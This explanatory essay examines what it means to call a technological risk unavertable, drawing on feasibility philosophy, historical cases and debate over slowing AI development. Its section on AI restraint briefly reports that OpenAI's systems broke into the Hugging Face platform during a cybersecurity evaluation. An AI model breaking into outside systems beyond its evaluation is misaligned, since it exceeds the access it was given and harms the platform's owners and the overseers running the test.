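# Telling "very hard" from "impossible" when judging whether a technological risk can be averted

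## What does it mean to say that a technological risk cannot be averted?

Governments, scientists and campaigners have proposed stopping, slowing or limiting the use of technologies that can do great harm, including bomber aircraft, nuclear weapons, the editing of human embryos and, most recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many people accept the danger but reject such proposals because they think "it can't be stopped". This claim may be about the laws of nature, money or how politicians are likely to vote. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another, so the first step is to find out which the speaker means.

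In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) described a puzzling attitude among people who feared that AI might kill everyone. In her caricature, they first propose to build a godlike, perfectly good AI that would prevent the dangerous kind. When others call this extremely ambitious, they answer that it is important and that they are very smart. They give up after fifteen years of work. Someone then suggests trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI, but they refuse because this would require coordinating a great many people and they "aren't delusional".

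Grace's main complaint was that these people held the two plans to different standards of ambition. They saw a huge obstacle in the technical work as a reason for a huge effort, but a huge obstacle to slowing AI down as a reason to drop the idea. Without claiming that slowing AI down would be easy, she argued that it is far from obvious that this is much harder than designing safe versions of machines able to take over the world before anyone else builds dangerous ones. She "could go either way" on whether any near-term attempt to slow AI was a good idea, tentatively guessed that it was, and asked mainly that people think about the option before dismissing it. Her evidence came from people she knew, and she acknowledged that it was only one person's view of a large community.

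One defence of the double standard is that a technical project needs one group to succeed once, whereas restraint needs everyone to keep refraining. But the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that once anyone knows how to build a safe AI far more capable than people, others can use the same ideas to build unsafe ones, out of incompetence or because they have a different notion of safety. The safety work would then have to succeed for every such system ever built. If Nielsen is right, the technical plan also depends on what everyone else does, unless the owners of the first safe system use it to stop all the others, which is roughly the purpose proposed for the godlike AI.

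Since 2022, it has become harder to call slowing AI development unthinkable. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", after the company's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some OpenAI researchers went further and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People still dispute whether a slowdown could work, and Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what exactly the difficulty is supposed to be.

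### Five claims in one sentence

To avert a risk is to prevent the harm, or to delay or shrink it by enough to matter. Restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology, or to do so more slowly, because of its dangers. It includes more than bans; Grace counts a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers toward less risky work, and a halt to some kinds of system until there is strong reason to think them safe. Parties have a coordination problem when the outcome for each depends on what the others do, so that they must act together to get the result they prefer. Two companies have this problem if each would slow down if the other did, but would race otherwise. Grace uses some simple games to argue that AI developers may face this milder problem rather than the arms race that people usually assume. An outcome is feasible if some identifiable person or group could bring it about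 within a stated time, a plain definition that philosophers' formal accounts refine.

With those terms in hand, "it can't be stopped" may express any of the following:

1. No possible action would work. The British politician Stanley Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, told Parliament that "no power on earth" could protect the man in the street from bombers.
2. No action by the speaker would work. An AI company that paused on its own would achieve little, as the developer Anthropic has pointed out and the legal publication Lawfare agrees.
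3. It would cost too much. A speed limit of walking pace would prevent most deaths from cars, at the price of nearly everything that makes cars useful.
4. Nobody will try. The nuclear powers could dismantle all their warheads, but none of them shows any sign of meaning to.
5. It can be delayed but not prevented for ever. Doctors who prescribe an antibiotic sparingly put off the day when bacteria resist it, and probably do no more than that.

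To say in the full sense that a risk cannot be averted is to say that no possible action would avert it. That is hard to support, because it covers actions that nobody has thought of yet. Baldwin supported his claim with arithmetic. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector of sky that a town's defenders had to watch would hold between ten and several hundred cubic miles of air. He argued that they could never put up enough aircraft to catch raiders in that much cloud and fog, but he assumed that they would not know where to look. An editor's note to a reprint of the speech, *The Air Threat*, credits Baldwin with being right in 1932, when there was "as yet" no effective defence. Within a few years, radar gave fighter pilots enough warning to climb, and engineers had made fighters fast enough to catch the bombers. In the Battle of Britain, many German bombers did get through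 and wrecked parts of British cities, but according to Wikipedia's *The bomber will always get through*, they came nowhere close to destroying the country. Baldwin's evidence supported only the claim that there was no effective defence yet, but he said that "no power on earth" could protect people from being bombed. Nielsen describes this mistake in general terms as confusing not knowing of a solution with there being none.

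A claim that the speaker cannot avert a risk is much narrower than a claim that no one can, but people tend to widen it without noticing. Fortune (2026) cites experts who hold that no AI company can credibly slow down alone, since less cautious rivals would gain ground. They say this is why people inside the companies want government to step in with one set of rules for everyone and a neutral way to verify a slowdown. People can conclude from the same premise either that a slowdown is hopeless or that someone else must act. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes individual restraint, in which one developer slows down by itself (for instance by using up a lead it has built), from collective restraint, in which several slow down because of an agreement or outside rule. Grace complains that writers who ask what "we" can do usually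 mean the United States or the small community of people who work on AI safety, and conclude that there is no good move when that group has none. But if the United States would accept limits and holds back only for fear of China, China is in an excellent position to propose them.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, distinguishes futures in which governments find it "effectively impossible" to restrain AI from futures in which they still can, but only by making great economic, political or social sacrifices. If states stopped trusting the devices that monitor what AI chips are doing, they could still switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Restraint would remain possible, although losing everything useful the chips had been doing might be an excellent reason to refuse.

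Barnett also shows why a judgement that a risk cannot be averted should specify when it applies. He lists fifteen developments that could remove governments' option of restraint, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. States' refusal to admit inspectors is reversible, because leaders can change their minds. But a catastrophically dangerous model cannot be recalled once its developer has published it and thousands of people have downloaded it. So it could be wrong to call a risk unavoidable today but right to do so in five years, even if the technology is no more dangerous by then. These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he concedes that nobody can say in advance exactly where a point of no return lies.

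"Nobody will try" is a prediction about people's choices, and people in power sometimes make it about their own. In US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the pause some people wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the hearings, links the remark to a belief that technology is inevitable and a reluctance to consider laws that would slow AI down. But the remark itself only predicts a decision in which Blumenthal had a vote.

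*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) separates doubts about two assumptions behind an international halt to dangerous AI development, that enough governments could agree to it and that they could enforce it. Evidence about treaties in general bears mostly on the first assumption, and evidence about chips and inspections mostly on the second. The two doubts do affect each other. Carlsmith observes that people are less likely to set up a scheme they expect to fail, and that if each side assumes the other will cheat, the prediction can be self-fulfilling.

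Speakers rarely keep to one of these meanings. Baldwin began by saying that no power on earth could protect people from being bombed. A few minutes later he said that the only way to disarm completely in the air was to abolish flying, which is a remedy that requires a sacrifice. He added that mankind had never been known to go back on an invention, which is a forecast based on history. Near the end he recalled at least three inventions that were proposed for use in the First World War but never used, and suggested that if young men came to feel the same way about the bomber, "the thing will be done".

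### What counts as averting

Whether a risk can be averted also depends on what counts as averting it. One example is heritable genome editing, which alters the DNA of human eggs, sperm or embryos so that the resulting children can pass the change on. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and he was later imprisoned in China. In May 2025 three organisations representing the scientists and companies closest to the field called for a ten-year worldwide pause (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). The call has no legal force and aims only to guide national legislatures (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). The organisations repeated it that November, after news of commercial efforts to normalise the practice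 (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). By September 2026 a New York start-up, Origin Genomics, was setting out to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026).

Whether the risk of gene-edited babies can be averted depends on what averting it means. If it means that no edited child is ever born, it has been impossible since 2018, when the first births were reported. A permanent ban from now on would require every country with capable laboratories to keep and enforce its law for ever, and it is hard to be confident that they all would as the technique improves and companies press for change. A ten-year delay would require far less. Countries that already forbid the practice would have to keep their laws until 2035, and the rest would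 have to pass similar laws or at least discourage their scientists. If the aim is to reduce the harm by keeping such births rare while the methods are still unsafe, the world has largely managed it so far. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. A person who says "you can't stop gene-edited babies" is therefore right that it is too late to prevent every such birth and may well be right about a permanent ban, but has given little reason to think that a delay or a reduction in harm is impossible.

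People who demand a permanent solution often treat a temporary one as worthless. In a passage Grace quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, argued that restraint by every powerful developer "just delays this time limit" unless progress in computer hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. Grace suspects that this reflects a habit of treating any delay that cannot last for ever as no delay, though she allows that her suspicion may be unfair. She replies that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, in which research continues, governments change and the public may change its mind, as it did about the new coronavirus in February 2020.

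Carlsmith offers a rough way to judge how long it is worth delaying superintelligent AI. Delay postpones benefits if a safe version would cure diseases and reduce other dangers. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on the relative weight one gives to people now alive and to the survival of civilisation. Carlsmith thinks safety research could reduce the risk by that much each year for some years, though maybe not for decades. The calculation assumes that restraint works perfectly and has no side effects, so it helps to judge whether a delay would be worthwhile but not whether anyone can achieve one.

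### What each mistake costs

Someone who wrongly calls a risk unavoidable gives up a remedy that would have worked. Nielsen grew up worrying about the hole in the ozone layer, which governments have since largely dealt with through the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting the chemicals responsible. If they had decided in the 1980s that no such treaty could hold, they would not have tried one, and they might never have found out that it would have worked. With AI, the same mistake could lead to human extinction. Carlsmith remarks that if people admit that humanity would survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, but still rule out restraint, they are in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

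Treating an unavoidable risk as avertable can also hurt people. Baldwin despaired over the time diplomats had "wasted at Geneva" trying to limit the size of aeroplanes and prohibit the bombing of civilians, because he expected any desperate country to break such promises. The bombing of cities in the Second World War bore him out on that point, and a government that had relied on the promises would have left its people less protected than one that built fighters. Carlsmith, who favours serious work on restraint, lists ways that even a well-meant attempt at it could do harm. An international regime might concentrate power over AI in very few hands. Cautious countries might unwisely give up their lead to authoritarian ones. A clumsy campaign might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. If a pause collapsed, several years of stored-up progress could reach society at once, before it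 had time to adapt.

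## When is an outcome infeasible, and when is it only costly or unlikely?

An outcome is feasible if someone could bring it about, but "could" has more than one sense. A government with the legal power to ban a popular pesticide could do so tomorrow in one sense, but in another sense it could not, because farmers would vote it out of office.

In *The feasibility issue*, the philosopher Nicholas Southwood sorts definitions of feasibility into three families, based on cost, probability and possibility. Southwood finds serious faults in all three, and these faults show what else people may mean when they call something impossible.

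### Cost, probability and possibility

Juha Räikkä, Allen Buchanan and David Miller have each argued that an outcome is feasible if someone can achieve it without undue moral or practical cost. Completely open borders would then be infeasible for the United States if opening them did disproportionate harm. Southwood objects that "Would it cost too much?" and "Can we do it?" seem to be different questions. The difference matters because people deciding what to discuss are right to leave out infeasible options, but may need to include a terribly costly one, since every alternative may cost even more. For example, a surgeon who can save a patient only by amputating a leg should still consider amputation, however dreadful it is.

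Unpublished research by Matthew Lindauer and Southwood suggests the same. People resist calling a very costly proposal feasible, but that resistance can disappear once someone states the costs openly. Perhaps they had called the proposal infeasible because they had been given no other way to object to its costs.

Other philosophers define feasibility in terms of probability. An outcome can be feasible without being likely, since Australia could invade Tuvalu even though it almost certainly will not. In 2007 Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood therefore proposed that an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. By this test, the Australian government can feasibly resettle refugees in Australia rather than offshore, because it would probably succeed if it tried, even though it is strongly disposed not to. Stamping out recreational drugs is infeasible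 because the government would fail however hard it tried. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith developed this conditional account further in *Political Feasibility*, treating feasibility as a relation between agents, their actions, the outcomes and the historical setting.

The usual objection concerns people who are unable to try. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological fear of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning in water that contains harmless ones. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, so the conditional account makes the rescue feasible. But there is no prospect of his trying, and many people think it wrong to say he could have done it. *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (Southwood and Gilabert, 2016) discusses this kind of inability. Governments seldom suffer from anything like a phobia. A cabinet that refuses a ban for fear of losing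 an election might well agree if the polls changed, so it is unwilling rather than unable.

The third approach is to explain feasibility by possibility. Consistency with the laws of nature is far too weak a test, since those laws don't rule out one private citizen settling the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians alone. David Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, therefore considers what is possible with the resources people have. He borrows from economics the production possibility frontier, which is the limit of what an economy can make from its labour, capital and materials. To these resources he adds technology, institutions and people's capacity to be motivated. On his account, an outcome is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have now, or with resources they could build up from them.

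Southwood objects to this with the case of a person who wins ten different lotteries in a single day. That would take no resources beyond the price of the tickets, so it is possible in Wiens's sense, but hardly anyone would call it feasible. Wiens accepts that his condition is necessary but not sufficient for feasibility, so an outcome that meets it may still depend on a fluke.

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood later rejected all these accounts, including the conditional one that Southwood had helped to invent. Southwood proposed instead that calling an action feasible marks it as a fit subject for deliberation, something a decision could settle. Nobody can sensibly deliberate about whether to win ten lotteries, because deciding to win makes no difference. Whether or not this definition is right, it helps explain why a mistaken judgment that an option is infeasible is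 likely to persist: people stop considering the option.

### A yes-or-no test and a measure of degree

For judging proposals to restrain a technology, the most helpful of these accounts is the conditional one as Lawford-Smith states it in *Understanding Political Feasibility*. She gives two definitions. Binary feasibility is whether an outcome can come about at all:

BF(O) if and only if ∃A P(O | A) > 0

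An outcome is binary-feasible, or feasible in the yes-or-no sense, if at least one agent has an available action that would give the outcome a probability above zero. The agent does not have to be likely to take that action. O stands for the outcome, which should come with a date, and BF(O) for the statement that O is binary-feasible. A stands for an action open to some agent, meaning a person or an organised group, during the period in question. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", and P(O | A) is the probability of O if the agent does A.

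Scalar feasibility is how probable the outcome is given the best available attempt:

SF(O) = P(O | maxA)

Here maxA is the action, out of all those open to any agent, that gives O its best chance, and SF(O) is a number from 0 to 1. Lawford-Smith uses the example of breaking a window to explain why the best action is chosen. The feasibility of breaking the window is the chance that it breaks when someone throws a brick at it, not when someone merely stares at it.

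Almost every political proposal passes the binary test, because a proposal fails only if it has no chance at all, whoever acts and whatever they do. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a theory that would give every citizen more than the average income, which is arithmetically impossible. Abolishing nuclear weapons passes, and so does winning ten lotteries in a day. If the chance of winning each lottery is one in ten million, the chance of winning all ten is one in 10⁷⁰, which is not zero. She keeps the test this weak because a stricter one might lead people to give up on very good outcomes that they could have reached. But a test this weak settles very little. A campaigner who proves that a worldwide ban is "possible" in this sense has given no reason to expect it to work, and an opponent who calls it impossible in this sense has to prove that nothing anyone does could bring it about, which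 is extremely hard. Most of the disagreement is about the size of SF(O).

That number depends heavily on whose wishes one treats as fixed. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation among the circumstances that can make an agent fail, but leaves out the agent's own. In her example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving, because he could do it if he chose. It is not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Kim would have to lift the restrictions first and is not about to. She treats the agent's own motivation differently because people should not escape an obligation by refusing to meet it. On this view, a minister's unwillingness to ban a technology does not make a ban any less feasible for that minister, even if the minister says "we can't" instead of "we won't".

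She treats effort the same way. If a man could save his marriage only by spending all his time and money to stage his wife's favourite opera, that would be very hard, but he could do it. Trying to double one's money by betting it all on black at a casino is easy, but it fails more than half the time.

Wiens objects that leaving out the agent's own motivation lets a moral purpose determine what the concept means. Even well-meaning people may be unable to bring themselves to cooperate when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will do the same. He suggests that this is how international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. The objection is reasonable as a point about how people use the word, but for deciding what to do, it is better to consider the fear separately from its causes. If the other countries really would cheat, that already lowers the chance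 that an attempt succeeds, and so lowers SF(O). If they would not, the attempt would probably succeed, and only a mistaken fear prevents countries from making it. The remedy then is reassurance, and people who call cooperation infeasible make the fear worse.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a fact that rules an outcome out, while a soft constraint only makes it less likely. Some hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, always hold. Others are temporary. For example, a builder cannot spend more than he could obtain by any means before the deadline, though he may have more next year. Some hold only for particular agents. A person who speaks only English cannot address a meeting in Portuguese today, but someone fluent in Portuguese can.

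Lawford-Smith says the most obvious soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural. A law that offends citizens' religious beliefs will meet resistance and may fail, but a government can sometimes change people's incentives, or wait while education changes their views.

Many limits are temporary, so what agents can do later depends on what they do now. The English speaker can enrol in a Portuguese class this week and give a speech in Portuguese in a few years. A state without inspectors cannot enforce a ban on a pesticide this year, but it can start training them. In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) adds that some limits are limits of knowledge. Space flight was always consistent with the laws of nature, but it was infeasible relative to what people knew in the early twentieth century. Baldwin's 1932 claim about bombers was likewise true relative to what people knew at the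 time.

Wiens doubts that an infeasible outcome can become feasible. He argues that if a long and complicated route leads to an outcome, it was feasible from the start. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, offers same-sex marriage in the United States as a counterexample. Only 12.6% of Americans supported it in 1988. By 2014 support had reached 54.9%, partly because younger and more tolerant generations had replaced older ones, and in 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. Silva denies that any series of steps made this outcome highly feasible in the 1980s. Specifying a date for the outcome largely resolves the disagreement. Nationwide same-sex marriage had very poor prospects of being achieved by 1990, whatever its supporters did, but much better prospects by 2015.

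Reformers can also plan for such changes. Silva describes "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now but take effect many years later, so that voters and businesses have less reason to fight them.

Wiens makes the more basic criticism that the line between hard and soft constraints is false. He argues that there are hard limits to the money, institutional capacity and cultural support that people can obtain, even if those limits are hard to locate. People must also be able to obtain enough of every resource at once. In his illustration, a reform requires 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. A government might obtain any one of these, but only by using up what it needs for the others. He adds that people who call something infeasible usually have political or economic limits in mind. President Goodluck Jonathan of Nigeria, for example, was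 not referring to laws of nature when he said that 2017 was "not feasible" for the start of an African free-trade area.

Silva replies that if some economic or institutional limits are absolute, they were hard constraints all along, and this doesn't show that there are no soft ones. Lawford-Smith had already listed the absolute limit of a budget as a hard constraint. Silva's example of a soft constraint is the opposition to health-care reform in the United States. Other countries run cheaper and better systems, so the United States has the means. The obstacles are political culture and vested interests, which reformers might overcome by persuasion or bargaining. Silva also points out that resources belong to particular agents. A group of volunteers may have to choose between campaigning for better health care and campaigning for electoral reform, but a senator can help a health bill simply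 by voting for it.

Silva has the stronger argument about the distinction itself, but Wiens's point about joint limits still matters in practice, because several soft obstacles can combine into a hard one. A government might be able to overcome each objection to a ban but lack the time and goodwill to overcome them all before the technology spreads. Anyone who claims this has to show roughly where the limit lies, but Wiens himself doubts that people can estimate the limits of the feasible with any confidence, especially beyond the medium term. That doubt applies equally to confident claims that a ban would succeed.

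### One ban, three agents

Whether an outcome is infeasible depends a lot on who is acting. Suppose a new pesticide would wipe out wild bees, only four countries have factories that can make it, and the aim is for nobody to make it for the next ten years.

One manufacturer could stop production and lobby its government to pursue a ban, with a 20% chance of persuading it. That government could ban the pesticide and try to form a coalition with two of the other producing countries, with a 10% chance that both join. The coalition could then threaten the fourth country with trade sanctions and send inspectors to every factory. There is a 75% chance that the fourth country would give in, and then an 80% chance that the ban would hold for ten years. We assume for simplicity that these are the best actions available to each agent and that no other route leads to a ban.

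| Agent | Steps that must still succeed | Chance of a ten-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | Persuade its government, form the coalition, win over the fourth country, keep the ban | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.2% |
| One state | Form the coalition, win over the fourth country, keep the ban | 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 6% |
| Coalition of three states | Win over the fourth country, keep the ban | 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% |

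The pesticide, the factories and the laws of nature are the same in every row. The head of the firm might reasonably say "we can't stop this", meaning that the firm has about one chance in eighty. But she would be wrong to conclude that nobody can stop it, because a coalition that tried would probably succeed. She would be wrong even if her own firm's chance were exactly zero. Binary feasibility requires only that at least one agent have some chance, and SF(O) is the chance given the best action open to any agent, which here is the coalition's 60%. Experts who say that no AI company can credibly slow down alone are making a claim about the firm's row, and we can infer little from it about the other two.

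The 60% is the chance of success if the coalition exists and tries, so reading it as a forecast would be just as bad a mistake. The single state's figure is so low because the two other governments are reluctant, and a calculation for one state has to count the motives of others. The coalition's figure leaves those motives out because they are the coalition's own. A forecaster has to put them back, along with the chance that the first government makes any attempt. If that chance is 10%, the ban has a 0.6% chance of happening, a hundredth of its scalar feasibility for the coalition.

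### Groups that cannot yet act

The 60% figure applies to a coalition that nobody has formed yet, and philosophers disagree about whether such a figure can apply to a group before it exists. This problem affects most claims about coordination, because the group that would have to act is usually "the industry", "the world" or "humanity".

Lawford-Smith's definitions apply only to agents, including organised groups such as a union or a state. Lawford-Smith's *What 'We'?* (2015) adapts conditions from Philip Pettit and David Schweikard for when a collection of people becomes an agent. Someone must establish common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people must intend to let these guide their own decisions, and someone must then assign the roles. A few friends can easily meet these conditions, but humanity does not. It is unclear what it would mean for humanity to try to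 give up a technology, so nobody can work out how likely such an attempt would be to succeed. The claim that humanity could simply decide not to build a technology is therefore no better supported than the claim that humanity cannot avoid building it.

A claim about a group also can't be turned into a claim about each member. Lawford-Smith imagines three friends who find a broken-down car that takes three people to push. Two of them detest the driver and sit down by the road. It would be good if all three pushed, but it does not follow that the third should push alone, since that would achieve nothing. In her earlier paper, she likewise refuses to call worldwide carbon neutrality feasible merely because every country could take steps that would achieve it if the others did the same. Her own binary test seems to give a different answer, since some country's efforts presumably have at least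 a tiny chance of bringing the others along. Her refusal makes more sense as a warning that the scalar feasibility for any one country is low.

Southwood thinks the trouble may lie in tying feasibility to agents at all. If only agents can do things, then every claim about what an unorganised group can do is false, or neither true nor false. But many of the most important questions in politics are about whether scattered people could become organised. Restating such claims in terms of individuals also loses something, because even if every member can do her part, the members may not be able to work together. Similarly, democracy might come to Equatorial Guinea through the gradual growth of institutions and social norms, even if no person or group could establish it. Southwood suggests that such cases may need a very different account of feasibility, but concedes that this is controversial.

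People sometimes act together without any organisation. Lawford-Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Virginia Held, in which a passenger attacks another in a subway car while five strangers look on. Any two of the five could probably have stopped the attacker, and they didn't need a meeting to work out what to do. This works when everyone wants the same thing and the roles are obvious. Lawford-Smith argues that climate change is different because the roles are varied and people acting independently are unlikely to choose the right ones. Limiting a technology is usually more like the climate case than the subway case. Some countries would have to close factories, others to inspect them, and others perhaps to pay compensation, and none of them could guess its part by watching the rest.

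Lawford-Smith proposes that individuals in such cases have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. They can signal that they will cooperate if others do, persuade the unwilling, or make the first move once enough people have signalled. A person can do each of these alone, often with little effort. She admits that these steps may fail, because people who are all willing in principle may still not agree on aims, roles or a leader.

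She also accepts that, on her view, she cannot call a death avoidable if twenty unorganised bystanders let it happen, since no agent had control over it. This is hard to believe, and for technological risks it would mean that a danger was unavoidable simply because governments had not yet set up a body to deal with it.

Analysts can work around the problem by estimating separately how likely existing agents are to create the group and how likely the group would be to succeed. In the pesticide example, the estimates are 10% and 60%. They rest on different evidence, since governments' willingness to join a coalition is weak evidence about whether its inspectors could find a hidden factory.

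## Why do people mistake difficulty for impossibility?

People usually judge at a glance whether a proposal sounds feasible, and seldom work out its chance of success for each group that might attempt it. Southwood lists three mistakes people make in these quick judgments. They may call a proposal infeasible because they don't expect it to happen, because they think it wrong or too costly, or because a narrower version of it is infeasible.

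### Answering a different question

Whether it is a mistake to treat "unlikely" as "infeasible" depends partly on who is speaking. Southwood gives the example of Professor Procrastinate, who does not finish reviews on time. A journal editor who knows this has good reason to send a paper to someone else. Procrastinate is in a different position when turning the paper down as "not feasible", because the only obstacle is Procrastinate's own failure to get on with the work. Similarly, a car maker can reasonably plan on the assumption that parliament will not ban petrol cars in the next five years. But a member of parliament who votes against the ban because it will never pass is using a forecast of the vote to decide how to vote. If enough members do the same, they will defeat a ban that most of them want.

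Moral objections can also be mistaken for practical ones. Police could find most of the guns that people make at home with 3D printers by searching every house in the country. Someone who says "you can't search every house" probably means that doing so would be monstrous. Lindauer and Southwood's experiments suggest that moral views influence what people call feasible. They explain this as people confusing the question they were asked with one that their values make more pressing, such as whether anyone should do the thing.

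Psychologists have found something similar in judgements about what is possible. For *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman gave people short stories about someone with a problem, such as a driver whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and asked whether various solutions, 144 in all, were possible. Some were ordinary, like hailing a taxi, some were physically impossible, like teleporting to the airport, and others were improbable, irrational or immoral, like hijacking the next car. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the rest had time to think. The hurried group called as many as half of the immoral actions impossible, compared with a quarter in the other group, according to Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017). Phillips reports in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*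 (2017) that the hurried group's figure for immoral and irrational actions together was almost 40%.

Phillips thinks this shortcut is usually useful, because a stranded driver who stopped to consider every conceivable solution, including hijacking and levitation, would miss the flight. But it may also affect more considered judgements. In a philosophy blog post, Phillips (2017) adds that when people decide whether someone was forced to do something, their answers follow their quick sense of what was possible rather than their reflective one.

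Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the main effect in a registered report, a study whose design a journal accepts before data collection. The effect varied with how bad the action was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. Watkins and Brandt also expected the effect to change in stories about war, where people consider killing enemy soldiers permissible, but it did not change in the way they predicted.

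These experiments concern snap judgements about what one person could do, so they are weak evidence of how officials judge policies they study for months. They are more relevant when someone first suggests a policy and others decide whether it deserves study.

People can be right to conclude that a policy is infeasible because it is wrong. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2020), in *Do Normative Facts . . . Matter to What is Feasible?*, argue that what people can feasibly accomplish depends partly on values. If the police found house-to-house searches so outrageous that they refused to carry them out, the injustice of the policy would lower its chance of success. But anyone who argues this way needs evidence beyond their own disgust that the police would refuse.

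The third mistake Southwood describes is rejecting a broad proposal because one version of it cannot work. His example is someone who judges a carbon-neutral economy infeasible because they have assumed that petrol prices must not rise, and have forgotten that they made this assumption. Grace suspects that many people who dismiss slowing AI are picturing either terrorism or an implausibly utopian agreement among all the world's countries. She lists more mundane possibilities, such as companies agreeing in advance on when they would pause, or regulators restricting the sale of chips. These may be ineffective, but the difficulty of reaching a worldwide agreement is not evidence that they are.

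### Exaggerating the obstacles

Grace also describes a habit of treating any pressure greater than zero as if it were unlimited. People notice that companies can make money from a dangerous technology and conclude that nothing could hold them back. She quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Those pressures are real but not necessarily unlimited. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930, so the demand for penicillin must have been enormous, and nobody was trying to stop it, yet minor obstacles delayed it for a decade.

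The example shows that strong demand does not always produce a technology quickly. It does not show that demand for AI is weak, and companies now spend far more on AI than anyone spent on mould in the 1930s. In each case, we have to estimate how strong the pressure is and how strong whatever opposes it is.

People who exaggerate the pressure in favour of a technology often dismiss anything that opposes it. Grace says they regard a regulation as worthless unless it will obstruct every dangerous project, and a temporary delay as no delay. A rule that stopped eight out of ten laboratories from working with a dangerous virus would leave two that could still cause a pandemic, but it would prevent most of the accidents if the laboratories were equally careful. It would be useless only if the remaining two took over all the work of the others, and one can investigate whether they would.

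Grace's "can't do attitude" is harder to pin down. She imagines inviting two friends to the beach. One has no towel and no transport but finds a way to go. The other says that a parcel is due, it's windy and a jacket needs washing, and once you have solved those problems, says it will soon be dinner time. Grace thinks people respond like the second friend when they discuss slowing AI. But a careful engineer also lists one obstacle after another. Asking what would change the person's mind helps to tell the two apart. Someone who doubts that inspectors could find hidden laboratories should become more hopeful if tests show that they can. If the person instead raises a new objection each time one is answered, the objections are probably not the reason for their view.

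Many people also consider only what their own group could do. Grace says that if anyone in the world has a good strategy, and you can talk, you probably have one too. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied, much as researchers in the United States did. Getting a reply to an email is much easier than changing a government's policy, but people who assume they have no influence abroad rarely try to contact anyone there.

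### "I don't know of a solution"

Baldwin did not know how to stop bombers and concluded that nobody could. Nielsen sees a kind of hubris in such pessimism. In the 1970s and 1980s many people expected population growth to end in catastrophe. Urbanisation, birth control and better food production have since removed most of that danger, and some people now worry that populations will shrink. The prices of solar power, wind power and batteries have also fallen further than Nielsen expected, making climate change easier to limit than many people had thought.

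Experts can make this mistake too. Admiral William Leahy, who was chief of staff of the American armed forces when the Second World War ended, said that the atomic bomb would "never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But someone who knew only about ordinary explosives had good reason to think it absurd that two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. An expert's judgment that something is impossible is strong evidence only if the expert understands the ways it might be done. An expert on missile treaties, for example, may know very little about how to monitor a laboratory.

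But unforeseen solutions don't always appear. Nielsen hoped for decades that unexpected progress would make his worries about superintelligent AI obsolete, but says the problem instead seems to be getting rapidly worse. Earlier problems had solutions nobody foresaw, which is a reason to keep looking, but we can't infer from this how likely we are to find one in time.

### Guessing what other people would accept

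Many claims that a policy is politically impossible are guesses about what other people would accept. Researchers have tested such guesses most thoroughly for climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes. When asked how many of their fellow citizens would say yes, they guessed 43% on average. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries, and 81% of respondents underestimated the figure for their own country. Psychologists call this shared mistake about what other people think pluralistic ignorance. It can discourage action, because people who expected more of their fellow citizens to contribute were also more willing to contribute.

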